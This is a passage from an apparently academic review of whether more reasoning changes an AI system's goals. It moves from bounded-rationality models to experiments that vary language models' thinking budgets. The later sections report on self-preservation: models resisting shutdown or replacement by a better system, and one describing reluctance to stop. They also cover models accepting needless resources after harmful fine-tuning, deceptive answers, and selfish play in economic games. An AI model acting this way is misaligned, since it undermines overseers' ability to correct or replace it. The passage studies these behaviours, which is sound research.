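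Suppose the observer does restrict the planner, and assumes an ideal agent of the kind Hay and colleagues describe. The agent faces the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one, but the safe action is now worth 0.55. Before any simulation, the agent estimates the risky action's value at 0.5, so it always chooses the safe one. After one simulation the estimate is either 2/3 or 1/3, and the agent takes the risk half the time. The table continues the calculation for free simulations.

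| Simulations | How often it takes the risk | Average estimate for the risky action | Expected value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.5 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| no limit | 45% | 0.5 | 0.651 |

An observer who ran a thousand copies of this agent would see a large, repeatable shift towards risk as the copies thought longer, even though their utilities and average estimate stay the same and their choices keep improving. If the safe action were worth 0.45, every copy would start by taking the risk, and one simulation would make half of them choose the safe action. Because every copy makes the same choice before thinking, any shift must be away from that choice, so its direction depends on which action was slightly ahead at the start.

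If the copies' average estimate for the risky action had risen, that predictable shift would have violated the reflection condition, so the copies could not be ideal. The shift still wouldn't show a change of goal, as the earlier example of the agent that kept thinking of new ways to win illustrates.

An ideal agent's estimates can also seem to drift. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) describes two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. The agent picks a room and then opens one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold €10 or nothing. If the agent must choose a box blindly, both rooms are worth €5. If it can look into every box after entering, it gets €10 whenever at least one box is full, so the first room is worth €7.50 and the second about €9.69. An agent that expects to think later will therefore prefer the second room before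 it has done that thinking.

Sezener and Dayan distinguish two kinds of estimate for such multi-step decisions. The *static value* assumes that the agent will do no more computing, and the *dynamic value* assumes that it will resolve all its remaining uncertainty. Further computation leaves the dynamic value unchanged on average but can predictably raise the static value. In the two-box room, the static value is €5 before the agent looks and €7.50 on average afterwards. A researcher who asked an agent how good the room was, both before and after it looked, might therefore find that its answers drifted upward even though nothing had gone wrong.

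### A standard model of limited choice

Many models of limited agents build in some randomness instead of describing each computation. In Ortega and Braun (2012), *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, an agent starts with a first guess, a probability q_i of taking each action i before it evaluates anything. It then chooses action i with probability

p_i = q_i · exp(βU_i) / Σ_j q_j · exp(βU_j)

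where β measures the resources it spends on the decision. At β = 0 it follows its first guess, and as β grows it becomes certain to take the best action. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two actions with utilities of 0 and 1. Its chance of taking the second action is 10% at β = 0, about 45% at β = 2 and about 86% at β = 4. It goes from usually choosing one action to usually choosing the other, with the same utilities throughout.

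*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) shows that an agent can produce exactly these probabilities by drawing possible actions from its first guess until it accepts one. A higher β means a longer search on average. In the example, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one with probability exp(−β), so it needs one draw at β = 0, about 4.5 on average at β = 2 and about 8.6 at β = 4. The agent doesn't need to consider how long to search, so it avoids the regress of thinking about thinking.

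The rule can also account for changes in people's apparent values. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) had people divide money between themselves and someone else. Generous people became more generous under time pressure and less generous when made to wait, while selfish people did the opposite. Chen and Krajbich explain both effects with a single comparison process that starts closer to a person's usual choice, so they don't need to assume that reflection changes people's values. This starting point plays much the same role as the first guess of 0.9 here.

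However, β and the utilities enter the rule only as a product, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility. If the second action's chance rises from 45% to 86%, an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether the agent searched about twice as much or came to care twice as much about the difference between the actions. Ortega and Braun prove more generally that if β changes while the first guess and the final choices stay the same, the utilities must change to compensate.

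Choices among three or more actions allow a further test. If only β changes, every difference in utility is multiplied by the same number. As β rises, an action gains probability as long as its utility is above the agent's current average, which is also rising. So an action may become more likely and then less likely as resources grow, but it can't become less likely and then recover. An observer who saw such a recovery could infer that the agent wasn't following this rule with a fixed first guess and fixed utilities.

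That would not be enough to reject goal invariance. The ideal agent in the previous table has constant utilities, yet it takes the risk in 50%, then 33%, then 50% of cases. An observer who assumed the exponential rule would wrongly conclude that this agent's goal kept changing.

### One objective or a changing one

Tree search, the method that made AlphaZero so strong at chess and Go, is a practical example of the same ambiguity. A trained network assigns each legal move a probability as a first guess. The program then simulates continuations, mostly of moves that have a high initial probability, have scored well so far or have rarely been simulated. It then picks a move with probability proportional to how often it simulated that move.

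Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the resulting probabilities approximately maximize

average value of the move − λ_N · (distance from the network's first guess)

where λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N). N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of legal moves and c a constant. Once there are more simulations than moves, the penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In a position with 30 moves, going from 100 to 10,000 simulations cuts its weight to about an eighth.

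The exponential rule also maximizes average utility minus a penalty, which is 1/β times the distance from the first guess. Grill and colleagues measure that distance in the opposite direction, so their probabilities differ somewhat. The table applies both rules to the same two actions, with first-guess probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0 and 1.

| Weight of the penalty | Chance of the better action, exponential rule | Chance of the better action, tree search |
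|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 91% |

We can describe the program as having a single objective, winning, with more simulations bringing it closer to the best move. We can also describe it as having a different objective for each number of simulations, N. When N is small, the objective includes staying close to the program's first guess as well as winning, and the weight on staying close shrinks toward zero as N grows. Both descriptions use the same formula and imply the same moves. In a real search, the estimated values also change as N grows, which makes the two descriptions even harder to tell apart.

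The first description seems better for AlphaZero, because the penalty reflects how the search divides its effort. Nobody wanted the program to keep to its first guess, and Grill and colleagues improved its play at small search budgets by computing the best trade-off exactly. But this judgement relies on knowing how the program works. If a trained network stayed close to its first answer when it had little time, an observer would need other evidence to tell whether it valued that answer or lacked the time to improve it.

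### Inferring a goal and a thinking budget together

An observer who specifies the kind of search an agent performs may be able to estimate its goal and its amount of thinking at once. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate this with three mazes. In the first, only a blue star is available, and the agent goes to it. In the second, an orange star is available too, and the agent goes to that instead. In the third, the orange star is just as far away, but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue one. An agent that prefers orange but can look only a few steps ahead would behave this way, but a perfect planner would not, whatever the rewards for the two stars. The exponential rule cannot explain the third maze, because its probabilities depend on how good a route is and not on how hard it is to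 find.

Their method treats the budget as an unknown number of search steps and finds the rewards and the mixture of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. This is practical for any search that can stop at any time with a usable answer, because one long run also gives the answer for every shorter budget.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the maze and the colour game, the rival was a version of the exponential rule. In chess, the rival used a fixed amount of search and adjusted how much that search relied on its first guess.

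| Task | Correct predictions, rival model | Correct predictions, inferred budget |
|---|---|---|
| maze | 20% | 44% |
| colour game, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| chess, players grouped by rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| chess, games grouped by time limit | 43.61% | 44.15% |

In the maze experiment, the agents were simulated by the same kind of search that the method assumes. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly but still mispredicted more than half of their actions. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards. So in the most favourable case, the method was more accurate about how much the agents thought than about what they wanted.

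In the colour game, one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The method is barely better than its rival in one comparison and worse in the other, although the budgets it infers are plausible. It models the weakest players as using words literally and the stronger ones as sometimes considering how a listener would interpret them. In chess, it infers more search for stronger players and for slower games. But Jacob and colleagues first learned how good each position was from a larger set of games, then kept those values fixed while estimating budgets. The chess test therefore assumes that players' goals stay the same across time limits. To test that assumption, a researcher would have to let the values differ between fast and slow games and check whether that predicted new moves better.

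Later work has mostly addressed the competence half of the problem. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program that learns from human games how long people think in each position and searches longer where people would think longer. Its playing strength was, on average, within 49 rating points of its opponents', whose ratings ranged from 1000 to 2600. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds limited memory to the constraints. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) keeps the task's goal fixed and infers how individuals differ in their actions and effort.

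Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, instead train a model on examples of behaviour with known goals, then use it to infer the goals behind new behaviour. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier test with poor planners. The method needs no explicit theory of planning, but someone must supply the goals in the training examples, and a trained agent's goals are what is in dispute.

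Response times offer another kind of evidence. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that noisy choices reveal preferences only with assumptions about the noise, and that data on response times can replace those assumptions. In the usual model, evidence accumulates noisily at a rate equal to the difference in utility, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. Suppose one person has a utility difference of 1 and a threshold of ½, and another has a difference of ½ and a threshold of 1. Both choose the better option 73% of the time, so their choices alone can't distinguish them. But the second person takes four times as long on average, which shows that they have a weaker preference and decide more carefully.

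*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) extends this approach to other decision models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that one method of learning people's rewards cannot adapt to every new person from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of people who disagree.

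All these methods depend on a model of how people decide. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) warn against inferring that a choice was intuitive because it was fast. Once they allowed for how strongly people preferred one option, neither type of choice they compared was systematically faster. A language model's reasoning length may not follow the accumulation model, since it depends partly on how often an attempt runs into trouble.

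### Tests that the theory implies

The theory suggests four ways to look for a changed goal in a trained agent. These are inferences from the results above and not established methods, and each needs its own assumption about the planner.

Researchers should test intermediate budgets as well as a short and a long one, because almost any account can fit just two points. In the earlier corridor example, testing every depth of lookahead shows that the agent stops eating when it looks three steps ahead, exactly where pacing begins to earn more. That supports a fixed reward with deeper planning, because a goal that changed with thinking could have switched at any depth.

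*ThinkJev* (2026) describes a way to run such a test on a language model with little compute. It samples one piece of reasoning and adds a closing sentence to copies cut off after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and to the full reasoning. Each copy then gives the answer the model would have reached if it had stopped reasoning at that point. All the answers come from the same line of thought, so differences between separate attempts don't affect the comparison. If an option's probability falls and then recovers, the researcher should still check whether a few simulated results could explain this, as they did for the ideal agent.

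**Tasks with a known reward.** If researchers know what counts as success and what the agent is able to do, they can ask whether extra thinking goes towards that success. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores how fully an agent uses its abilities, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for full use. For example, if random play earns 20 points, full use of the agent's measured abilities would earn 60, and the agent earns 50, its score is 0.75. If more thinking raised both the agent's points and its abilities but left this score unchanged, the agent would appear to be pursuing the same goal more competently.

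The measurement fails when the agent can't reach the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that a mouse that can't get to the cheese does as well by wandering at random as by trying. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes of the agent's internal representations. Some tasks should also make the reward conflict with something else the agent might want, since ordinary Sokoban puzzles could not reveal a second goal.

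The researcher can check **the average direction of estimates** by asking the agent how good each option is, before and after thinking, and averaging the changes over many questions. If the goal hasn't changed, the average should be close to zero, even where the choices shift a great deal. He et al. used a version of this test for probabilities to measure drifting beliefs. For multi-step tasks, the question has to specify how much thinking the agent will be able to do later, or the test will give a false alarm in cases like the two rooms. An average of zero doesn't prove that the goal stayed the same, because changes can cancel out, for example if thinking made an agent value loyalty more in half the cases and less in the other half.

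**Giving the agent the result.** If thinking affects a choice only through what it reveals, the agent should make the same choice when someone else supplies the result. The ideal agent always takes the risk when told of one successful simulation and never takes it when told of one failure, just as if it had run the simulation itself. For a language model, a researcher could let one copy reason at length, extract the facts it worked out, and give only those facts to a fresh copy with the smallest budget. If the fresh copy switches from A to B, the new facts are enough to explain the switch. This test would also help with the tree-search ambiguity. An agent that kept its first guess only for lack of time would now abandon it, while an agent that valued the guess would still keep it.

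If the fresh copy still chooses A, the agent's goal may have changed while it thought. But the copy may instead distrust the supplied facts, so the test works best with results it can check quickly, such as the factors of a large number. The copy may also need more time to see what the facts imply. Even if the copy switches, the agent's goal may have changed, because a summary can pass on a value along with the facts. For example, a summary might report that the customer can't afford the upgrade, but add that the customer's savings matter more than the sale. The addition is a standard for judging results, so a copy that switches after reading it doesn't show that the goal stayed the same.

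In a stricter version, the researcher tries to leave the agent nothing to work out. The researcher describes two outcomes completely and asks which one the agent prefers, first with a small computing budget and then with a large one. An agent with fixed utilities should give the same answer both times if it already knows how it ranks the two. That condition is easy to meet for sums of money but much harder to meet for a moral dilemma, where the agent may still be working out what its own standard implies.

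## What language models do when only their thinking is varied

Few experiments on language models include tests like these, but many keep a model's weights fixed and change how much it reasons. A shift in the answers could reflect a changed estimate, a changed utility, or a trained habit of answering one way directly and another way after reasoning, whatever that reasoning contains.

### How researchers vary the thinking

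Capping reasoning tokens comes closest to varying only how much a model thinks. Changing the effort level or switching thinking off also changes the prompt, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", bases its claims about the amount of thinking on caps and reasoning lengths instead.

Changing the effort setting may also have little effect on how long a model thinks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote about the same amount of reasoning on arithmetic problems at every effort level. If a model's answers stay the same at a higher setting, that may be because it didn't think for longer.

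Other researchers ask in the prompt for a certain number of reasoning steps, which may hint at the kind of answer they want. Still others compare an ordinary model with a separate model trained to reason. This varies the training as well as the thinking, so it can't show what thinking does to a fixed set of weights.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which nine models did worse after reasoning for longer. They found no such effect on standard arithmetic tests, so they wrote their own questions. In one type, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget grew. With irrelevant code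 in place of the statements, it fell to about 80%.

OpenAI's o3 ignored most of the irrelevant numbers but had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, it read about a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then had to say how many rooms there were. With larger thinking budgets set for it, o3 did better when extra distractors made the resemblance harder to spot. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 had learned to expect a difficult solution whenever it recognized a puzzle.

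In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. The longer Opus 4 reasoned, the less its predictions followed study hours and the more they followed sleep and stress, which made them less accurate. When the prompt also listed 16 other students with their grades, the predictions stayed close to study hours at every reasoning budget.

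This last result suggests that thinking worsened Opus 4's estimate of which habits matter. If thinking had instead weakened its goal of being accurate, a list of examples should not have helped much. The list helped because it supplied the correct habits. An ideal agent would not lose accuracy from thinking that used no resources, so these results count against the idea that more thinking always brings a trained agent closer to its objective, but they don't suggest that the objective changed.

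The size of the effect also depended on how Gema and colleagues obtained the longer reasoning. They sampled five attempts at each question without setting a reasoning budget and ranked them by length. On the fruit questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest. Its accuracy showed no such drop when they set the budget. As with error-incoherence, how long a model reasons without a set budget partly reflects how badly the attempt is going.

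*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an "alignment collapse" as reasoning gets longer. In its main experiments, however, "alignment" means staying accurate on mathematics and logic problems when the prompt contains nonsense text or wraps the problem in a nested story. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on competition mathematics.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Ordinary problems | Problems in a nested story | Share of accuracy lost |
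|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9% |
| 2,048 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 21% |
| 4,096 | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33% |

The loss grows because thinking helps much more on ordinary problems than on disguised ones. But accuracy rises in both columns, so thinking longer never made the model do worse. These figures don't measure the model's values. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues found that models were often less reliable at refusing disguised harmful requests with reasoning on, although they refused undisguised ones almost every time with it on or off.

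### Attitudes to being switched off

Gema and colleagues' most widely discussed result does concern values. They used 15 sets of questions about AI safety, including one on how models feel about being shut down. In a typical question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must say whether it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most. OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71% to 72%.

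With no reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about it. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop, but also questioned whether the reluctance was real. One long answer acknowledged that a better assistant would be the better outcome, but chose the unwilling option because that seemed to describe the model's reaction more honestly.

If we take that answer at face value, the model's beliefs changed. It still valued honesty and a good outcome for users, but it came to a different view of its own feelings. A change in the model's utility could also explain the answer, as could a habit of writing more emotionally in longer texts. We can't tell which explanation is right because the question was about a feeling and gave the model nothing to decide.

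The finding is also narrow. Gema and colleagues chose this task for closer analysis because it showed a clear pattern, while most other safety tasks showed little change or only noise. Hägele and colleagues had found that, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 could switch between two answers on almost every attempt, so on some of these questions it may have had no settled answer for thinking to change.

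Newer models gave different results on a different test. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, showed models the test scores of a deployed system and of a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model advised on the upgrade twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model advises against the upgrade as the deployed system but for it as the candidate. A model that answered at random would do this a quarter of the time, but it would make the opposite reversal just as often, and the researchers found that reversal to be extremely rare.

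More thinking lowered the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at low effort to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6% with thinking off to 41.6% with thinking on. A third comparison in the study, between two versions of Qwen3-30B, showed a similar drop, but those versions also have different weights.

If thinking only changed the model's opinion of whether a small improvement justifies an upgrade, the advice would change in both roles. A reversal means that the role itself affected the answer and that thinking reduced that effect. This fits the view that more thinking helps a model pursue the same objective better, if its objective is to give sound advice and the role biases its hasty answers.

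But Migliarini and colleagues suggest that reasoning for longer may also lead a model to realize it is being tested. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the rate from 33.2% to 19.7% in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B but made little difference in the ordinary version. A low rate can also come from a habit of deferring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but in a further test it agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with worse scores.

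The researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 only with thinking on, so their result doesn't show whether longer reasoning still makes newer Claude models more reluctant to be switched off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other self-preservation studies and concludes that their evidence cannot yet separate a drive towards self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario, a doubt that also applies to the researchers' result.

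### Harmful training that shows less after reasoning

In the studies so far, nobody knew the model's tendencies beforehand. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, created a known tendency and then varied the thinking. To create it, Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and changed the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data. Such training can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

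One set of 30 test questions, each in six wordings, offered the model resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. Only a clear refusal counted as aligned. Kaplan varied the thinking by cutting the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer. The table gives the share of aligned answers, calculated from the rates and differences that Kaplan reports.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Trained on correct advice only | Trained on 75% harmful advice | Trained on 100% harmful advice |
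|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 63.5% | 44.6% |
| 256 | 93.9% | 89.2% | 73.5% |
| 1,024 | 94.7% | 93.0% | 79.1% |
| 4,096 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 79.8% |

Without reasoning, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was 21 points behind the one trained on correct advice. After up to 256 tokens of reasoning, it was only 5 points behind, even though that limit usually interrupted its reasoning. For the model trained entirely on harmful advice, the same amount of reasoning cut the gap from 40 points to 20, and further reasoning left it at about 16.

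Kaplan describes this as reasoning hiding the change that training made, but part of the effect may be that reasoning reduces misaligned answers whether or not the training was harmful. With no reasoning, 15.6% of the correct-advice model's answers are misaligned, compared with 36.5% of the 75% model's. At 4,096 tokens, the figures are 3.3% and 7.7%. This is a 79% reduction for both models, so the 75% model still gives misaligned answers about 2.3 times as often.

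That can't be the whole explanation, because in Kaplan's main experiments, where the model could usually finish its reasoning, the same ratio fell from about 3.5 with reasoning off to about 1.4 with reasoning on. The measurements are also rough. The 75% model's gap without reasoning was 21, 23 and 30 points in three experiments.

To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Kaplan then replaced it with 256 tokens of filler, either a row of dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully.

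| Before the answer | Gap, 75% harmful | Gap, 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 22.9 points | 38.5 points |
| dots | 14.9 points | 30.8 points |
| repeated sentence | 14.7 points | 27.8 points |
| the model's own reasoning, 256 tokens | 4.7 points | 17.5 points |

The filler appears to have narrowed the gap a third to a half as much as real reasoning did. That would be hard to explain if thinking worked only by improving estimates, since a row of dots contains no argument against taking extra resources. A trained habit seems a better explanation. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Anything that looks like a reasoning phase might then bring back some of the model's earlier behaviour.

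However, the network performs calculations on every token, including filler dots, and later tokens can use the results, so some estimation could take place without appearing in the text. The effect of filler is uncertain. Kaplan compared filler with no reasoning in four cases on these questions, and only one difference was clearly above zero. The comparison was also not part of the original plan. Real reasoning clearly did more than filler, so its content seems to matter as well.

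In the model trained only on harmful advice, Kaplan found 22 cases out of 335 where the reasoning was aligned but the answer was not, and 5 where the answer was aligned but the reasoning was not. An agent that chose whatever its reasoning favoured would not give a misaligned answer after aligned reasoning. The harmful training seems to have affected some answers directly rather than through the reasoning, which supports the view that a trained network need not have a single objective behind everything it does.

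Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity, which changed steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. These measurements confirm that training altered the weights' effects, but Kaplan took them with reasoning switched off, so they can't show whether reasoning removed the altered tendency or only suppressed it.

All of this evidence comes from a single author and one small model. The study's second model, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase to vary. To test the habit explanation directly, Kaplan proposes including reasoning in the harmful training examples. If the model's harmful tendencies were then as visible with reasoning as without it, the original result would have depended on the mismatch between training and testing.

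### Honesty and stated values

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models, including open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered at once or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Without reasoning, they favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases. Reasoning made honesty more likely, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

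To check whether the models had found better arguments for honesty, the researchers had a second model read the reasoning, with any statement of the decision removed, and predict the choice. It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest but only 53% of the time, close to guessing, when it was deceptive. The deceptive choices therefore didn't follow from the written reasoning in any way the second model could detect.

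Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new answer or added noise to the network's activity, deceptive answers changed to honest ones far more often than the reverse. They propose that reasoning moves the model through many internal states, and that it tends to end up in the region where it answers honestly because that region is larger and more stable. This is similar to Hägele and colleagues' description of a dynamical system that settles somewhere without maximizing anything.

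However, much of that asymmetry would appear in any model that is usually honest. If a model drew every answer independently and was honest 80% of the time, drawing again would change 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones. Yuan and colleagues have stronger evidence from within single attempts. They took equal numbers of attempts that switched from honest to deceptive and the reverse, and asked for an answer after each sentence of reasoning. The model kept to honest answers for longer stretches than deceptive ones. But honest answers could be stable because the model's values favour them, so this result is also compatible with a fixed utility.

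GPT-4o's advice matched its stated values slightly less closely when it reasoned first. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked the model which of ten values, such as security and achievement, it would encourage in someone facing a given dilemma. The model then wrote advice for that person, either directly or after four steps of reasoning, and another model judged which values the advice promoted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the stated values and those the advice promoted was 0.1685 without the reasoning steps and 0.1785 with them.

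The difference is small. Each value could be encouraged, neutral or discouraged, and a rise of 0.01 means a shift of one step on one value in one of every five dilemmas. In a smaller comparison of four models, agreement between values and advice fell in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B but rose in Gemini 3 Flash. The model that judged the advice agreed only moderately well with human judges, scoring about 0.62 where 1 is perfect.

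A wider gap does not show that thinking changed any values either. The measure treats a value that the advice leaves out as neutral, so advice that focused on fewer considerations would move away from the stated list. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement and power in its reasoning and then left them out of its reply. Rakshit and colleagues think this may be a habit learned from training for socially acceptable answers. They also compared both kinds of advice with the same list of stated values. To learn whether thinking had changed those values, they would have to ask the model for the list again after it had reasoned.

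### Whether thinking makes preferences more orderly

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to the stricter test, in which a model is given descriptions of two outcomes and asked which it prefers. They wrote 100 sets of seven outcomes, where each outcome offers more of some good thing than the one before. They compared every outcome with 30 unrelated alternatives and asked about each pair 20 times. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should prefer an improved version of that outcome at least as often. The table shows how often the preferences across all seven outcomes contained no reversal.

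| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Thinking helped more than size, since the smallest model with thinking on was more orderly than either larger model with thinking off. This supports the view that thinking removes errors in applying a standard. A model that answers quickly might overlook a detail and rank a better outcome below a worse one, and reasoning would let it notice the detail.

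The test can't show that the models applied the same standard with and without thinking, because two different sets of preferences can both be orderly. A model also passes if it always chooses the same side, however good the outcome becomes, so thinking could raise the score just by making choices more extreme. Even with thinking on, at least a quarter of the series still contained a reversal. These reversals could be errors that more thinking would fix, or the models might have no complete ranking to apply.

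### Sharing and keeping in economic games

Several studies report that reasoning makes language models selfish. The most common test is the public goods game, in which each player can keep money or put it into a shared pot. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave four players 100 points each. They doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each player always ends up with more by keeping the points. But everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute everything and only 100 if nobody contributes.

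The largest differences in the study are between models. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, while its reasoning counterpart contributed in 2. The two models in each pair have different weights, so the reasoning model's extra training, rather than its longer thinking, could have caused the difference.

Two other comparisons keep the weights fixed. When the researchers had GPT-4o write out reasoning steps before deciding, its contributions fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came by the fifth or sixth step. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode had a much smaller effect. It contributed in 99 trials without thinking and 93 with it. In a simpler game, where a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none, its average gift fell from 41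 points to 32 when thinking was on.

GPT-4o's change looks like the strongest evidence here for a changed utility, but the game doesn't specify the player's goal. The instructions explain the payoffs without telling the player to earn as much as possible. In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o began by clarifying its objective and ended by protecting its self-interest. Its goal may have been to earn points for itself all along, and it may have needed a few steps to work out that contributing would lose some. Or the request for a formal analysis may have led it to adopt the goal that players have in textbook versions of such games.

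Li and Shirado also told GPT-4o, after its first answer, to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut contributions by 57.7%. A person given that instruction might well take it as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by stating the goal. They could tell each copy in one group to maximize its own points, and each copy in another group to maximize the total for all four players. If thinking only corrects estimates, longer reasoning should push contributions towards zero in the first group and towards 100% in the second. If contributions fell in both groups, the cause would have to be something other than better pursuit of the stated goal.

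Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game with seven players and fifteen rounds, in which players could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Their main result again compares different models. On average, ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 of their 20 tokens, and reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. But they also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three effort levels.

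| o3-mini's effort | Average contribution | Rounds with a contribution of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 9.28 | 7% | 43.7 |
| medium | 11.07 | 0% | 41.5 |
| high | 12.57 | 30% | 37.0 |

With the weights fixed, average contributions rose with effort, contrary to the headline, but payoffs fell. The high setting produced more large contributions and more very small ones. The three rows also differ in more than thinking, because each player's choices depend on what the other players did in earlier rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the high setting. *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows the risk of relying on a single run in such games. In one of its tests without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b averaged about 30% cooperation across three runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 28 points.

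Reasoning models also differ greatly from one another. In a collaboration task described in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), 39.3% of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold help or bargain over it, while the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained none. That difference would be hard to explain if reasoning generally made models selfish.

### Comparing the directions of change

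The table includes only comparisons that keep the weights fixed. Depending on the study, "more thinking" means a larger budget, a higher effort level, thinking switched on, or more prompted steps.

| Model | What was measured | Less thinking | More thinking | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | accepts being switched off | 60% | 47% | more self-preserving |
| o3 | accepts being switched off | 72% | 76% | slightly less self-preserving |
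| gpt-oss-20b | reverses its advice when it would be replaced | 69.8% | 37.9% | less self-preserving |
| Qwen3.5-9B, correct advice only | declines needless resources | 84.4% | 96.7% | less self-interested |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 75% harmful advice | declines needless resources | 63.5% | 92.3% | less self-interested |
| Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models | favours the honest option | about 80% | higher | more honest |
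| GPT-5.4 | ranks improved outcomes consistently | 41.3% | 58.6% | more orderly |
| GPT-4o | advice matches stated values (0 to 1) | 0.451 | 0.422 | slightly less consistent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | advice matches stated values (0 to 1) | 0.477 | 0.498 | slightly more consistent |
| GPT-4o | contributes to the group | 96% | 33% | less cooperative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | contributes to the group | 99% | 93% | slightly less cooperative |
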